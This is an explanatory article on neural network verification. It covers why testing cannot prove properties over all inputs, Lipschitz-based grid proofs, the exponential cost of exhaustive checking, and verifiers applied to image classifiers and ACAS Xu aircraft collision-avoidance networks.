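# Why neural networks cannot be checked on every input, and how analysis covers whole sets of inputs instead

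## What does it mean to check a neural network on every input?

Neural network verification tries to prove that a neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. It grew out of formal verification, the older practice of proving mathematically that a program or circuit satisfies its specification. People who build networks usually test them instead, by running them on a large collection of examples not used in training and counting the correct answers. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, points out that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so nobody can check all of it, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on inputs outside the sample.

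### Networks as functions

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list. For a grayscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the input is a list of 784 brightness values. If the network sorts pictures into ten classes, the output is a list of ten scores, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons to produce an output. Each neuron multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) opens with a very small example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which returns 7 for x = 3 and 0 for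 x = −2. The weights and biases are set during training and fixed afterward, so the trained network is an ordinary function that always returns the same output for the same input.

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is small enough to follow by hand:

y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2)

At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.25 the two sums are 0.25 and 0.75, so y = 1. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 0.5 both sums are negative and y = 0. Both inputs can range from −1 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a square in the plane.

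Even at this size, a network's behaviour can be hard to guess from a few runs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, compares two networks that each have two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. One has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. On three pairs of positive numbers, it returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to compute a slightly inaccurate maximum. But for (−10, −10) it returns 0.07, where the maximum is −10. Its output layer multiplies the three ReLU values by positive weights and adds 0.07, so it can never return anything smaller than 0.07.

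### Claims about a set of inputs

A property is a claim of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition", and the set it covers is called the input set. For the two-neuron network, the input set could be the whole square and the condition y < 2.5. A counterexample is an input in the set whose output violates the condition. The stricter property "y < 1.9 on the whole square" has a counterexample at (1, 0), where both sums equal 1 and y = 2. The property with 2.5 has none, but proving this takes either a case analysis of the two neurons or a careful bound on their sum.

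Engineers can sometimes write such properties directly from the network's job. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons. These networks take in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and they return an advisory, which is either "clear of conflict" or a turn. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. The input set contains every combination of speeds, angles and distances that meets this condition, and no list of test flights could include them all.

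The same approach fails for pictures because nobody can write down which lists of 784 numbers depict a handwritten 7. Albarghouthi observes that people train networks for tasks like this because they cannot define them mathematically. Researchers therefore use a narrower requirement that they can define. They start from one picture and check whether small changes to it alter the network's answer.

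The perturbation ball around an input is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of it. Unless stated otherwise, this means that each coordinate may change by at most ε. In the two-neuron network, the ball with ε = 0.1 around (0.5, 0) is the square where x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. For a picture of a 7 with brightness values from 0 to 1, the ball with ε = 0.1 contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. It includes slightly brighter and slightly darker versions of the picture, and an enormous number of versions with faint speckles. Local robustness means that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball. A single speckled picture in the ball that the network labels as a 1 would be a counterexample.

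Some useful properties compare two runs of a network, or two networks. Bollig lists a fairness property, under which two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender or ethnicity must get the same decision. Another property on the list requires a large network and a small replacement to choose the same class on every input in a given set.

### Test accuracy and adversarial examples

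Each test run checks a network on one input, but a property covers the whole input set, so a network can do very well on the tests while the property fails almost everywhere. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered this in image classifiers, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it return a different, chosen label. For each picture x, they minimised the size of the change r, subject to the conditions that the network assigns the chosen label to x + r and that x + r is still a valid picture. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard numerical method.

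"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) describes a search for small changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. The search succeeded for every network and picture the researchers tried, and the changed pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, a leading image recogniser of the time, label every picture in a randomly chosen set "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

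Their measurements on handwritten digits show that a network can score well on a test and still fail on slightly changed inputs. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, misclassified only 1.64% of the test digits and none of the training digits. Changes chosen by the search, averaging 0.058 per pixel, brought its accuracy on the training digits down to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the digits, so a tester who tried random noise, which is a sensible test, would have been reassured.

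Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises so well could fail on inputs so close to ones it classifies correctly. They suggested, without settling the question, that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set rarely contains one, yet lie near virtually every test case, much as the rational numbers lie near every real number. The comparison cannot be exact, because the output of these networks varies continuously with the input. If an input is clearly classified correctly or clearly misclassified, the same is true of all inputs close enough to it. The failures therefore fill small regions with nonzero volume, which random sampling seldom hits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) went further and argued that classifiers with excellent test results are not learning the true concepts behind the labels.

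The gap has not closed since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. A network with ordinary training correctly classifies 94.78% of the unchanged test pictures but 0.00% under attack. Training for robustness helps a great deal, and the top entry correctly classifies 73.71% of the pictures under attack and 93.68% of the unchanged ones.

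Even that 73.71% doesn't prove that the network is robust on the pictures that survived, because it only means that the attacks tried so far found no counterexample for them. *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) explains that attack methods can falsify a claim of robustness but cannot verify one. The second entry on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against the standard set of attacks, and a different attack then lowered its score to 73.10%. A new attack might lower it again.

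### Verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, or to find a counterexample. It returns "holds", "violated" or, in many cases, "unknown". For example, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built for the aircraft networks searches for an input that breaks the property. If it establishes that no such input exists, the property is proved.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. The two-neuron network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. On the square, neither x1 + x2 nor x1 − x2 can exceed 2, so y cannot exceed 4. A verifier that relied on this estimate alone would correctly prove "y < 4.5". For "y < 2.5", which is also true, it would have to answer "unknown", because an upper bound of 4 neither proves the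 property nor provides a counterexample.

Definitions of completeness vary a little. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it predicts every true property to be true. A program that answers "holds" to everything meets this definition, so completeness is useful only together with soundness. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a complete verifier never returns "unknown" and returns "violated" only when the property really is violated. If such a verifier is also sound and guaranteed to finish, every answer it gives is correct.

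### Refuting and proving

One run of the network is enough to refute a property, because anyone can feed it the claimed counterexample and look at the output. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which compares verifiers every year, relies on this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers do not generally know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must supply a counterexample. The organisers check that this input lies in the input set and run the network on it. If the output breaks the requirement, the tool that answered "holds" was wrong and loses 150 points, compared with the 10 points earned for a correct answer.

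Nothing comparable exists for the answer "holds". Suppose a tester runs the two-neuron network on a grid over the square, with both inputs going from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. That makes 441 runs, and the largest output is 2, comfortably under 2.5. Now add three more ReLU neurons:

y′ = y + 100·max(0, x1 − 0.94) − 200·max(0, x1 − 0.95) + 100·max(0, x1 − 0.96)

The added terms sum to zero wherever x1 is at most 0.94 or at least 0.96. Between those values, their sum rises linearly to 1 at x1 = 0.95 and falls linearly back to zero. No grid point has an x1 value in that strip, so the new network returns the same 441 outputs as the old one. At (0.95, 0), however, it returns 1.9 + 1 = 2.9, which violates the property. Since the old network satisfies the property and the new one does not, the 441 outputs cannot show whether the property holds.

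A finer grid does not help, because the tent can be narrower. Any finite list of test points leaves a gap somewhere between neighbouring values of x1, and a tent of height 3 fits into the gap. Since y is never negative, the output there passes 2.5. This holds for a million runs as much as for 441. (A computer stores only finitely many different numbers, so on a real machine the square is a finite set and a complete list of runs exists in principle, but it is usually far too long to carry out.)

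Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, reached the same conclusion about ordinary software and circuits, where testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit that multiplies two integers. An engineer who treats it as a black box can only test a sample of multiplications, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. His remedy was to take the mechanism's internal structure into account.

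Anyone who has a neural network can see that structure by reading its weights. The tent needs weights of 100 and 200 to rise and fall within such a narrow strip. The original network has only weights of 1 and −1, which limit how much y can change between neighboring grid points. No finite number of runs can prove a property over an infinite input set without some further fact of this kind about the function.

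## Why not try every input, or a fine enough grid of inputs?

Exhaustive checking means running the network on every input in the set, one at a time. Mathematically, the set is usually infinite, so the checking would never finish. On a computer, the set is finite but usually far too large to check. Infinity is the easier problem, because a single fact about the network can make it enough to check a finite grid of inputs. The number of inputs is a much harder problem, even with a grid.

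### How many inputs there are

Computers commonly store a number in 32 bits, which allows 2³² patterns, or about 4.3 billion. If a network has one such input, a machine that runs the network a million times a second can try every pattern in about 72 minutes. A second input multiplies the count by 4.3 billion, and the same machine then needs about 585,000 years. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs, which gives 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Limiting every input to values between 0 and 1 still leaves about 10⁴⁵ combinations, because about a quarter of all the patterns lie in that range.

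In general, n inputs with k possible values each have kⁿ combinations. Pictures and text have many more inputs than an aircraft controller, and the counts grow accordingly:

| Input set | Calculation | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| Grayscale pictures of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| Perturbation ball with ε = 8/255 around one colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels | up to 17³⁰⁷² | 10³⁷⁸⁰ |

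RobustBench's attacks may change each of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 picture by up to eight levels in either direction. This leaves 17 choices per value, or fewer for values close to black or full brightness. The set of pictures that can be made this way from one picture, called its perturbation ball, is far larger than the set of all 28 × 28 grayscale pictures. Even if each value could move by only one level in either direction, the ball would contain up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, pictures.

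A machine that had performed 10¹⁸ runs of a network every second since the beginning of the universe, 13.8 billion years ago, would have finished about 4 × 10³⁵ runs by now. That is enough to cover every combination of values for 14 pixels, or every prompt of seven tokens. Real machines are much slower, since the largest supercomputers perform around 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second and one run of a network takes thousands of operations or more. Faster hardware would barely help, because each doubling of speed covers only one more bit of input, and a pixel has eight bits. Covering all 784 pixels would take more than 6,000 doublings.

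Exhaustive checking does work when the inputs are few and coarse, but pictures and prompts are far outside that range.

### How a finite grid can be a proof

Neighbouring inputs usually give similar outputs, so a tester could run the network on a grid of inputs instead of all of them and let each run stand for the inputs around it. This can prove something about the whole input set if the tester knows how steep the network can be. Without that knowledge it proves nothing, because the output can form a narrow tent between grid points, as the 441 runs on the two-neuron network showed.

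The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Here the change in the input is the largest change in any one coordinate, to match the definition of the perturbation ball. The two-neuron network computes y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2). If x1 changes by p and x2 by q, the two sums change by p + q and p − q. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so y changes by at most |p + q| + |p − q|. This equals twice the larger of |p| and |q|, so L = 2.

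Every input in the square lies within 0.05 of some grid point in both coordinates. The largest output on the grid is 2 and L = 2, so no output in the square exceeds 2 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.1. The 441 runs, together with the value of L, therefore prove that y < 2.5. A single run at the centre of the square would have been enough, because y = 0 there and no input is more than 1 away, so y cannot exceed 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

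The network with the tent, which violates the property, has L = 102 because the sides of the tent have a slope of 100. At the grid points on either side of the peak, (0.9, 0) and (1, 0), the outputs are 1.8 and 2, which are 0.7 and 0.5 below the limit. At a slope of 102, the output could rise by 0.7 within a distance of 0.007. The peak is 0.05 away from both points, so a tester who knew L could tell that these runs don't rule out a violation there.

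The same reasoning works for any property once the tester measures the margin m, which is how far the output is from violating the property. For a classifier, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin at a grid point is m, the margin at any input within distance h is at least m − L·h, which is positive when h is smaller than m/L. One run therefore proves the property for every input in a cell of half-width m/L around the grid point. If the cells cover the input set, a finite number of runs is enough to prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

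If a property holds with some room to spare over a closed box of inputs, a fine enough grid can prove it. For example, if the margin never falls below 0.01 and L is an upper limit on its slope, a grid whose cells have a half-width just under 0.01/L is enough. If the property clearly fails at some input, it also fails in a small region around that input, and a fine enough grid has a point in that region. A program that keeps halving the cells will therefore settle every property except those where the margin touches zero without crossing it. Its proofs are valid only if L is a true upper limit on the slope, and it is hard to find a limit that is both valid and small.

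Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) worked this rule out for classifiers in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Each class score has its own Lipschitz constant, and the margin's constant is the sum of those for the correct class and its rival, because the correct score can fall while the rival score rises. If every grid point has a large enough margin for its cell, the distance to the nearest misclassified grid point overstates the distance to the nearest adversarial example by at most half the diagonal of a cell. When distance means the largest change in any pixel, half the diagonal equals the cell's half-width. With Euclidean distance, it equals the half-width times the square root of the number of pixels. For 784 pixels and a half-width of 0.1, the error can therefore be as large as 2.8.

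### The curse of dimensionality

Five cells with a half-width of 0.1 cover the interval from 0 to 1, with centres at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A network with five inputs therefore needs 5⁵ = 3,125 cells, which a laptop can handle in a moment. With 784 inputs the grid is still finite, but it has 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, cells, which is more than any computer can work through.

Even with five inputs, the grid needs many runs when the network is steep. If m/L is only 0.001, the tester needs 500⁵ runs, about 3 × 10¹³, which takes about a year at a million runs a second. A grid this fine would be pointless for 8-bit pictures, because neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 apart, so the grid would have more points than there are pictures.

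The mathematician Richard Bellman named this kind of growth the "curse of dimensionality" in his work on dynamic programming, a method for planning decisions in stages. The dimension is the number of quantities that can vary independently. At a spacing of 0.01, an interval of length 1 needs 100 points, and a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs 10²⁰. Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by 100 at this spacing, but each run of the network still checks only one cell. A test set of a million images of digits would check at most a million of the 10⁵⁴⁸ cells.

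The number of runs needed to prove local robustness can rise abruptly. Take the perturbation ball with ε = 0.1 around one digit. If m/L at the centre is more than 0.1, one run proves robustness for the whole ball. Xu and colleagues prove this one-point case as a theorem and use the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant as a safe radius. Now suppose that each run can cover at most 0.09 in each direction. The ball is a cube with sides of 0.2, and a cell with sides of 0.18 cannot contain two of its corners, so each corner needs its own run. The cube has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so a proof by this method needs at least 10²³⁶ runs.

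A tester who knows only the outputs and L, the limit on the function's slope, cannot do much better than a grid by choosing points more cleverly. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) proves this for the closely related task of finding a function's lowest value to within a given tolerance. Let N be the smallest number of cells that cover the input set, where the half-width of a cell is the tolerance divided by L. A grid solves the task with N runs, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than N − 1. To see why, suppose every run returns zero and the tester stops while some input is still outside the cells around the tested points. A function that is zero at all the tested points and dips with slope L at the uncovered input would have produced the same outputs, but its lowest value is further below zero than the tolerance allows.

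Measuring slopes as well as outputs does not help much. Benning shows that the hidden dip can be smooth and flat at every tested point, so the slopes there are zero too. If the slope can change only gradually, the exponent falls to half the dimension, but an exponent of 392 still requires far too many tests. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) contains a similar lower bound, which a uniform grid again attains.

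These are worst-case results, but adaptive search can also lose its advantage on ordinary functions in high dimensions. The LIPO algorithms draw random candidates and use the Lipschitz constant to skip those that cannot beat the best value found so far. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) proved in *LIPO+* that these algorithms quickly start to behave like pure random search as the dimension grows, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. This fits the counts above, since each run in a high-dimensional cube rules out so little of the volume that the algorithms can skip almost no candidates.

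### Using correlations between inputs

Real pictures occupy only a tiny part of the space of all pictures. Neighbouring pixels in them tend to have similar brightness, whereas nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grayscale pictures look like static. Checking only realistic pictures could therefore require fewer inputs. Benning's bound does fall in this case, because its exponent is the dimension of the input set itself, which is 2 for a smooth two-dimensional surface inside a 784-dimensional space.

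To benefit, the tester has to be able to describe the set. Suppose a network should still recognise a digit after someone brightens or darkens the whole picture by up to 0.1. All 784 pixels change by the same amount, so one number describes each picture in the set. If m/L is at least 0.001 throughout, 100 runs cover the set.

No comparable description exists for the set of all pictures of a handwritten 7. Examples show some members of the set but not its boundary, so nobody could confirm that a given collection of cells covers it. A proof that covered only natural pictures would also miss many of the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found, which differ from real pictures by faint patterns that a camera would rarely produce. Researchers who want to include these examples let every pixel vary independently, which brings back the full number of dimensions.

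### Verifiers that searched discretised inputs

Several verifiers from this period tried to make a finite search work. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV (Deep Learning Verification), which takes a picture, a region around it and a set of small steps, such as raising or lowering certain values by a fixed amount. DLV applies the steps one after another until it leaves the region, looking for a change of class. The steps may alter the input or the values of neurons in a hidden layer. DLV then repeats the search in the next layer with finer steps, which it computes with Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints.

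Huang and colleagues prove that a full search misses no counterexample if the steps are minimal, meaning that checking the class at both ends of each step is enough. A change of one brightness level in an 8-bit pixel is minimal, since no value lies in between. But searching in such steps means checking every input in the ball, with the counts given above. For larger steps, minimality is an assumption, and Huang and colleagues concede that computing minimal steps is not practical.

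An experiment with the tool DLV shows that a coarse grid can miss a change of class. A small network classified points in the plane as above or below a curve. DLV tested the input (3.59, 1.11) and eight points around it, within a region where each coordinate could vary by up to 1. The network gave all nine points the same class, although the region contains both classes. DLV found the change of class only when it went on to the first hidden layer.

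To handle pictures, Huang and colleagues also assumed that a picture's features are independent, so that DLV could alter them one group at a time. For handwritten digits, they allowed changes to at most 150 neurons in the first hidden layer, in groups of five. They estimate the work as 2 raised to the number of neurons, which gives about 10⁴⁵ for 150 neurons together but only 960 for 30 separate groups of five. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption, because a network may classify a 7 correctly after a change to its stroke or a change to the background, but misclassify it after both.

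With these restrictions, DLV ran on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For one street sign, it found an adversarial example after changing 6,346 neuron values in the second layer. For another, it varied up to 20,000 neurons, about 0.6% of the 3.2 million in that layer, found no adversarial example, and reported the image safe. That result covers only the chosen neurons and step sizes, so it is much weaker than local robustness for the whole ball.

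*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) reports that DLV scales to networks of more than a hundred million parameters, while *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) reports that its cost is exponential in the number of features. Both descriptions are accurate. A larger network makes each run slower, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of values that may vary. Huang and colleagues themselves call the complexity prohibitive for larger images.

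Wu and colleagues built a tool called DeepGame, which replaces the assumption of minimal steps with the condition on margins and Lipschitz constants. It treats the search as a game in which one player picks a part of the picture and the other changes it. The full tree of moves has roughly 10⁶⁰ nodes for small pictures and 10⁴⁷⁰ for the larger ones in the ImageNet collection, so DeepGame does not search all of it. A randomised search looks for closer and closer adversarial examples, while a systematic search works outward from the original picture and rules out adversarial examples at increasing distances. The distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two results, and the gap shrinks as the program runs.

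### Searching without a fixed grid

The DeepGO tool in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next input, instead of following a fixed grid. Suppose the margin must stay above 0 as one input goes from 0 to 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 2, so it cannot change by more than 2 per unit of input. Runs at 0 and 1 give margins of 1 and 0.6. Lines falling from these two points at 2 per unit bound the margin from below, and they meet at input 0.6, at a height of −0.2. A violation is still possible there, so DeepGO runs the network at 0.6. If the margin there is 0.4, the new lines meet at a height of 0.1 on both sides of 0.6, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere and three runs are enough to prove the property.

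With several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. For each value of the first input it tries, it searches over the second, and so on. If every search took ten runs, two inputs would need 100 runs and eight would need 10⁸. Ruan and colleagues reduce the work by always continuing the most promising unfinished search, but the running time still rises steeply with the number of inputs that vary. It depends much less on the number of neurons. On a network with two inputs and 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds. The earlier verifier SHERLOCK had taken almost eight minutes on a more powerful machine, and Reluplex had run out of time.

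The largest experiments with DeepGO used seven digit classifiers with 5 to 19 layers. The pictures were shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and eight of the 196 pixels could take any value from 0 to 1. For one picture of a 0, DeepGO calculated that the network's confidence in the correct answer stays between 74.36% and 99.98%. The confidences add up to 100%, so no change to those eight pixels can make another class win. Checking every combination of eight 8-bit pixels would take 256⁸ runs, or 585,000 years at a million runs a second. DeepGO avoids that enumeration, but the other 188 pixels had to stay fixed.

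The guarantee also requires a valid Lipschitz constant. Ruan and colleagues explain how to derive one from the weights. To speed up the search, they also propose estimating the constant as the steepest slope between runs so far, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. The estimate would eventually become large enough if the search continued forever, but a real search may stop before then. On the network with the tent, the slopes between neighbouring points of the 441-point grid never exceed 2, so the estimate would be far below the true value of 102.

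No formula for estimating the Lipschitz constant can fix this. *Index Information Algorithm with Local Tuning for Solving Multidimensional Global Optimization Problems* (2011) cites a theorem by Stephens and Baritompa that if a program knows a function has a Lipschitz constant but not its size, no finite number of runs lets it guarantee a lower limit on the function's values. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a later verifier in the same line that uses the same kind of estimate, so its bounds are guaranteed only if the factor happens to be large enough.

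### What replaced the grid

Later verifiers mostly stopped using grids of inputs and used the network's weights directly. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (Sidrane, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes one such change for inverse models, which estimate a hidden quantity from measurements, such as the fuel in an aircraft's tank from sensor readings. An earlier method by Zakrzewski combined a grid with Lipschitz constants to bound the error of such networks, but it worked only for networks with one layer, and the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

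Sidrane and colleagues wrote the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0-or-1 variable records whether a ReLU neuron is off or on, and a solver searches for the largest possible error. They tested this on a network that estimates a robot's position in a room from two distance measurements. The solver showed that the error never exceeds 3.95 feet in one direction and 3.96 in the other, for any position in the allowed area and any measurement noise within three standard deviations. The proof uses no grid, and its difficulty depends largely on how many neurons can be either on or off across the allowed inputs.

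## When can every input actually be checked?

Some networks have so few inputs, with so few possible values each, that a computer can check every combination. A network with ten on-or-off inputs has 1,024 possible inputs, and a laptop can run them all in well under a second. Engineers can sometimes make this possible for a larger network by rounding its inputs before it runs, which leaves fewer distinct inputs to check. They have done this with the aircraft collision avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified. Researchers have also run a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, on every input it can receive.

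### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

The aircraft networks imitate a system called ACAS Xu. It has five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system chooses among them using seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

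The designers of ACAS Xu computed its advisories in advance by dividing each quantity into steps and using dynamic programming to score all five advisories at every point of the resulting grid. In flight, the system rounds the sensor readings to the nearest grid point and looks up the scores there. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the full table of scores needed hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million points with five scores each, which still took more than 2 gigabytes. That was too large for certified aircraft computers, although a version under 120 megabytes would have fitted.

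Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but ran 50 times slower than the table. They then split the table by its nine values for the time to loss of separation and its five values for the previous advisory, and trained a small network on each of the 45 parts. Those two quantities select the network, so each network takes only the other five of the seven quantities as inputs.

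In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. Julian and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' smooth variation between grid points, where the table jumps from one entry to the next. In one simulated encounter, the networks issued an alert seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near collision.

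### Rounding the inputs

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed putting the table's rounding step in front of the network. If f is the network and q is the rounding, the aircraft uses f(q(x)) instead of f(x). All inputs that round to the same grid point then produce the same output, so the tester can check them all with one run and needs no Lipschitz constant.

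Regulations kept the original training table private, so Jia and Rinard generated a similar one with open-source software and trained their own networks on it. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each of the two aircraft, which gives 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 states. They compared exhaustive checking on one processor core with ReluVal running on several cores. ReluVal is a verifier that analyses a network's internal calculations. The small network had five hidden layers of 50 neurons and the large one had seven layers of 100.

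| Method | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, one property | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Rounded inputs, one property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Rounded inputs, all 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times longer on the large network than on the small one, while running the network on every state took only about twice as long. Once the tester has all the outputs, they can check another property of the same network without running it again.

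The property in the comparison specifies which advisory the network must give when an intruder is close and the previous advisory was a weak right turn. Jia and Rinard checked it on the 60 grid points within the property's limits. But the property covers directions from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and those below about −0.393 round to a grid point at −0.471, outside the limits. A complete check therefore also needs the 30 states with that direction, which take almost no extra computation but are easy to miss. The tester has to run every grid point to which some input in the set rounds, including those outside the set.

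The speeds on this grid stop at 200 feet per second, whereas the original networks accept up to 1,200. A grid with 12 values for each speed, as in the ACAS Xu tables that researchers examined in 2026, has about 9 million states per network. Running a network on all of these states would take about nine seconds at the rate of Jia and Rinard's large network.

Rounding the inputs produces a different function from the original network. The two agree at the grid points, but a proof about f(q(x)) does not establish what f does between them, so the guarantee holds only if the aircraft flies with the rounding step installed. Rounding also removes the smooth variation that Julian and colleagues credited for the networks' advantage over the table. Jia and Rinard consider this loss acceptable because the table gave effective advisories in simulation with the same kind of rounding. They also point out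 that if the tester runs the same code on the same type of hardware as the aircraft, the results include any small errors in the computer's arithmetic, which many verifiers ignore.

### Rounding a whole flight

A network can satisfy every property required of its individual advisories and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because a flight depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses rounding to check the whole flight. It assumes conditions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The program checks once a second for a collision, defined as the two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

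The program starts from the collisions and works backwards. Bak and Tran first divided positions into steps of 500 feet, speeds into steps of 100 feet per second and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. This gave 4 blocks of positions, 11 speeds for the aircraft, 12 for the intruder and 240 headings. Multiplying these by five previous advisories and two cases for vertical motion gives 1,267,200 groups of collision states.

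For each group, the program calculates exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It runs the networks on every rounded state in that region and keeps the states where a network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It then repeats these steps, going back one second at a time. If no states remain, the rounded system cannot reach that group of collisions. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range, it has found a path from a safe start to a collision.

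On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the flights with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one flight, an intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the aircraft flew at 114 feet per second. The aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path and would not have collided without the system, but the system advised right turns for nearly a minute and brought it back to within 254 feet of the intruder.

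In another flight, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but the network receives them as very different numbers. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input caused the collision.

Random testing seldom finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters with the two aircraft at the same altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. In all these collisions, the aircraft was flying at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, another 150 million simulations produced about seven collisions.

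Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system never reaches a collision when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, using position steps of 250 feet and speed steps of 50 feet per second. The proof applies only to the rounded system, but the collisions they found also occur with the original networks, including one between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

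These networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about any system now in service. Later work has moved away from rounding. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method that analyses the networks directly. On similar networks for vertical manoeuvres, it took 47 to 300 seconds to prove them safe or list all their counterexamples.

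### Checking the table itself

The ACAS Xu table has finitely many entries, so researchers can also compare the networks with it at every grid point. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) did this for five of the 45 networks in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the table's "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tables, since Boniol and colleagues used five tables of nearly 90 million states each, whereas Julian and colleagues used 120 million states in all.

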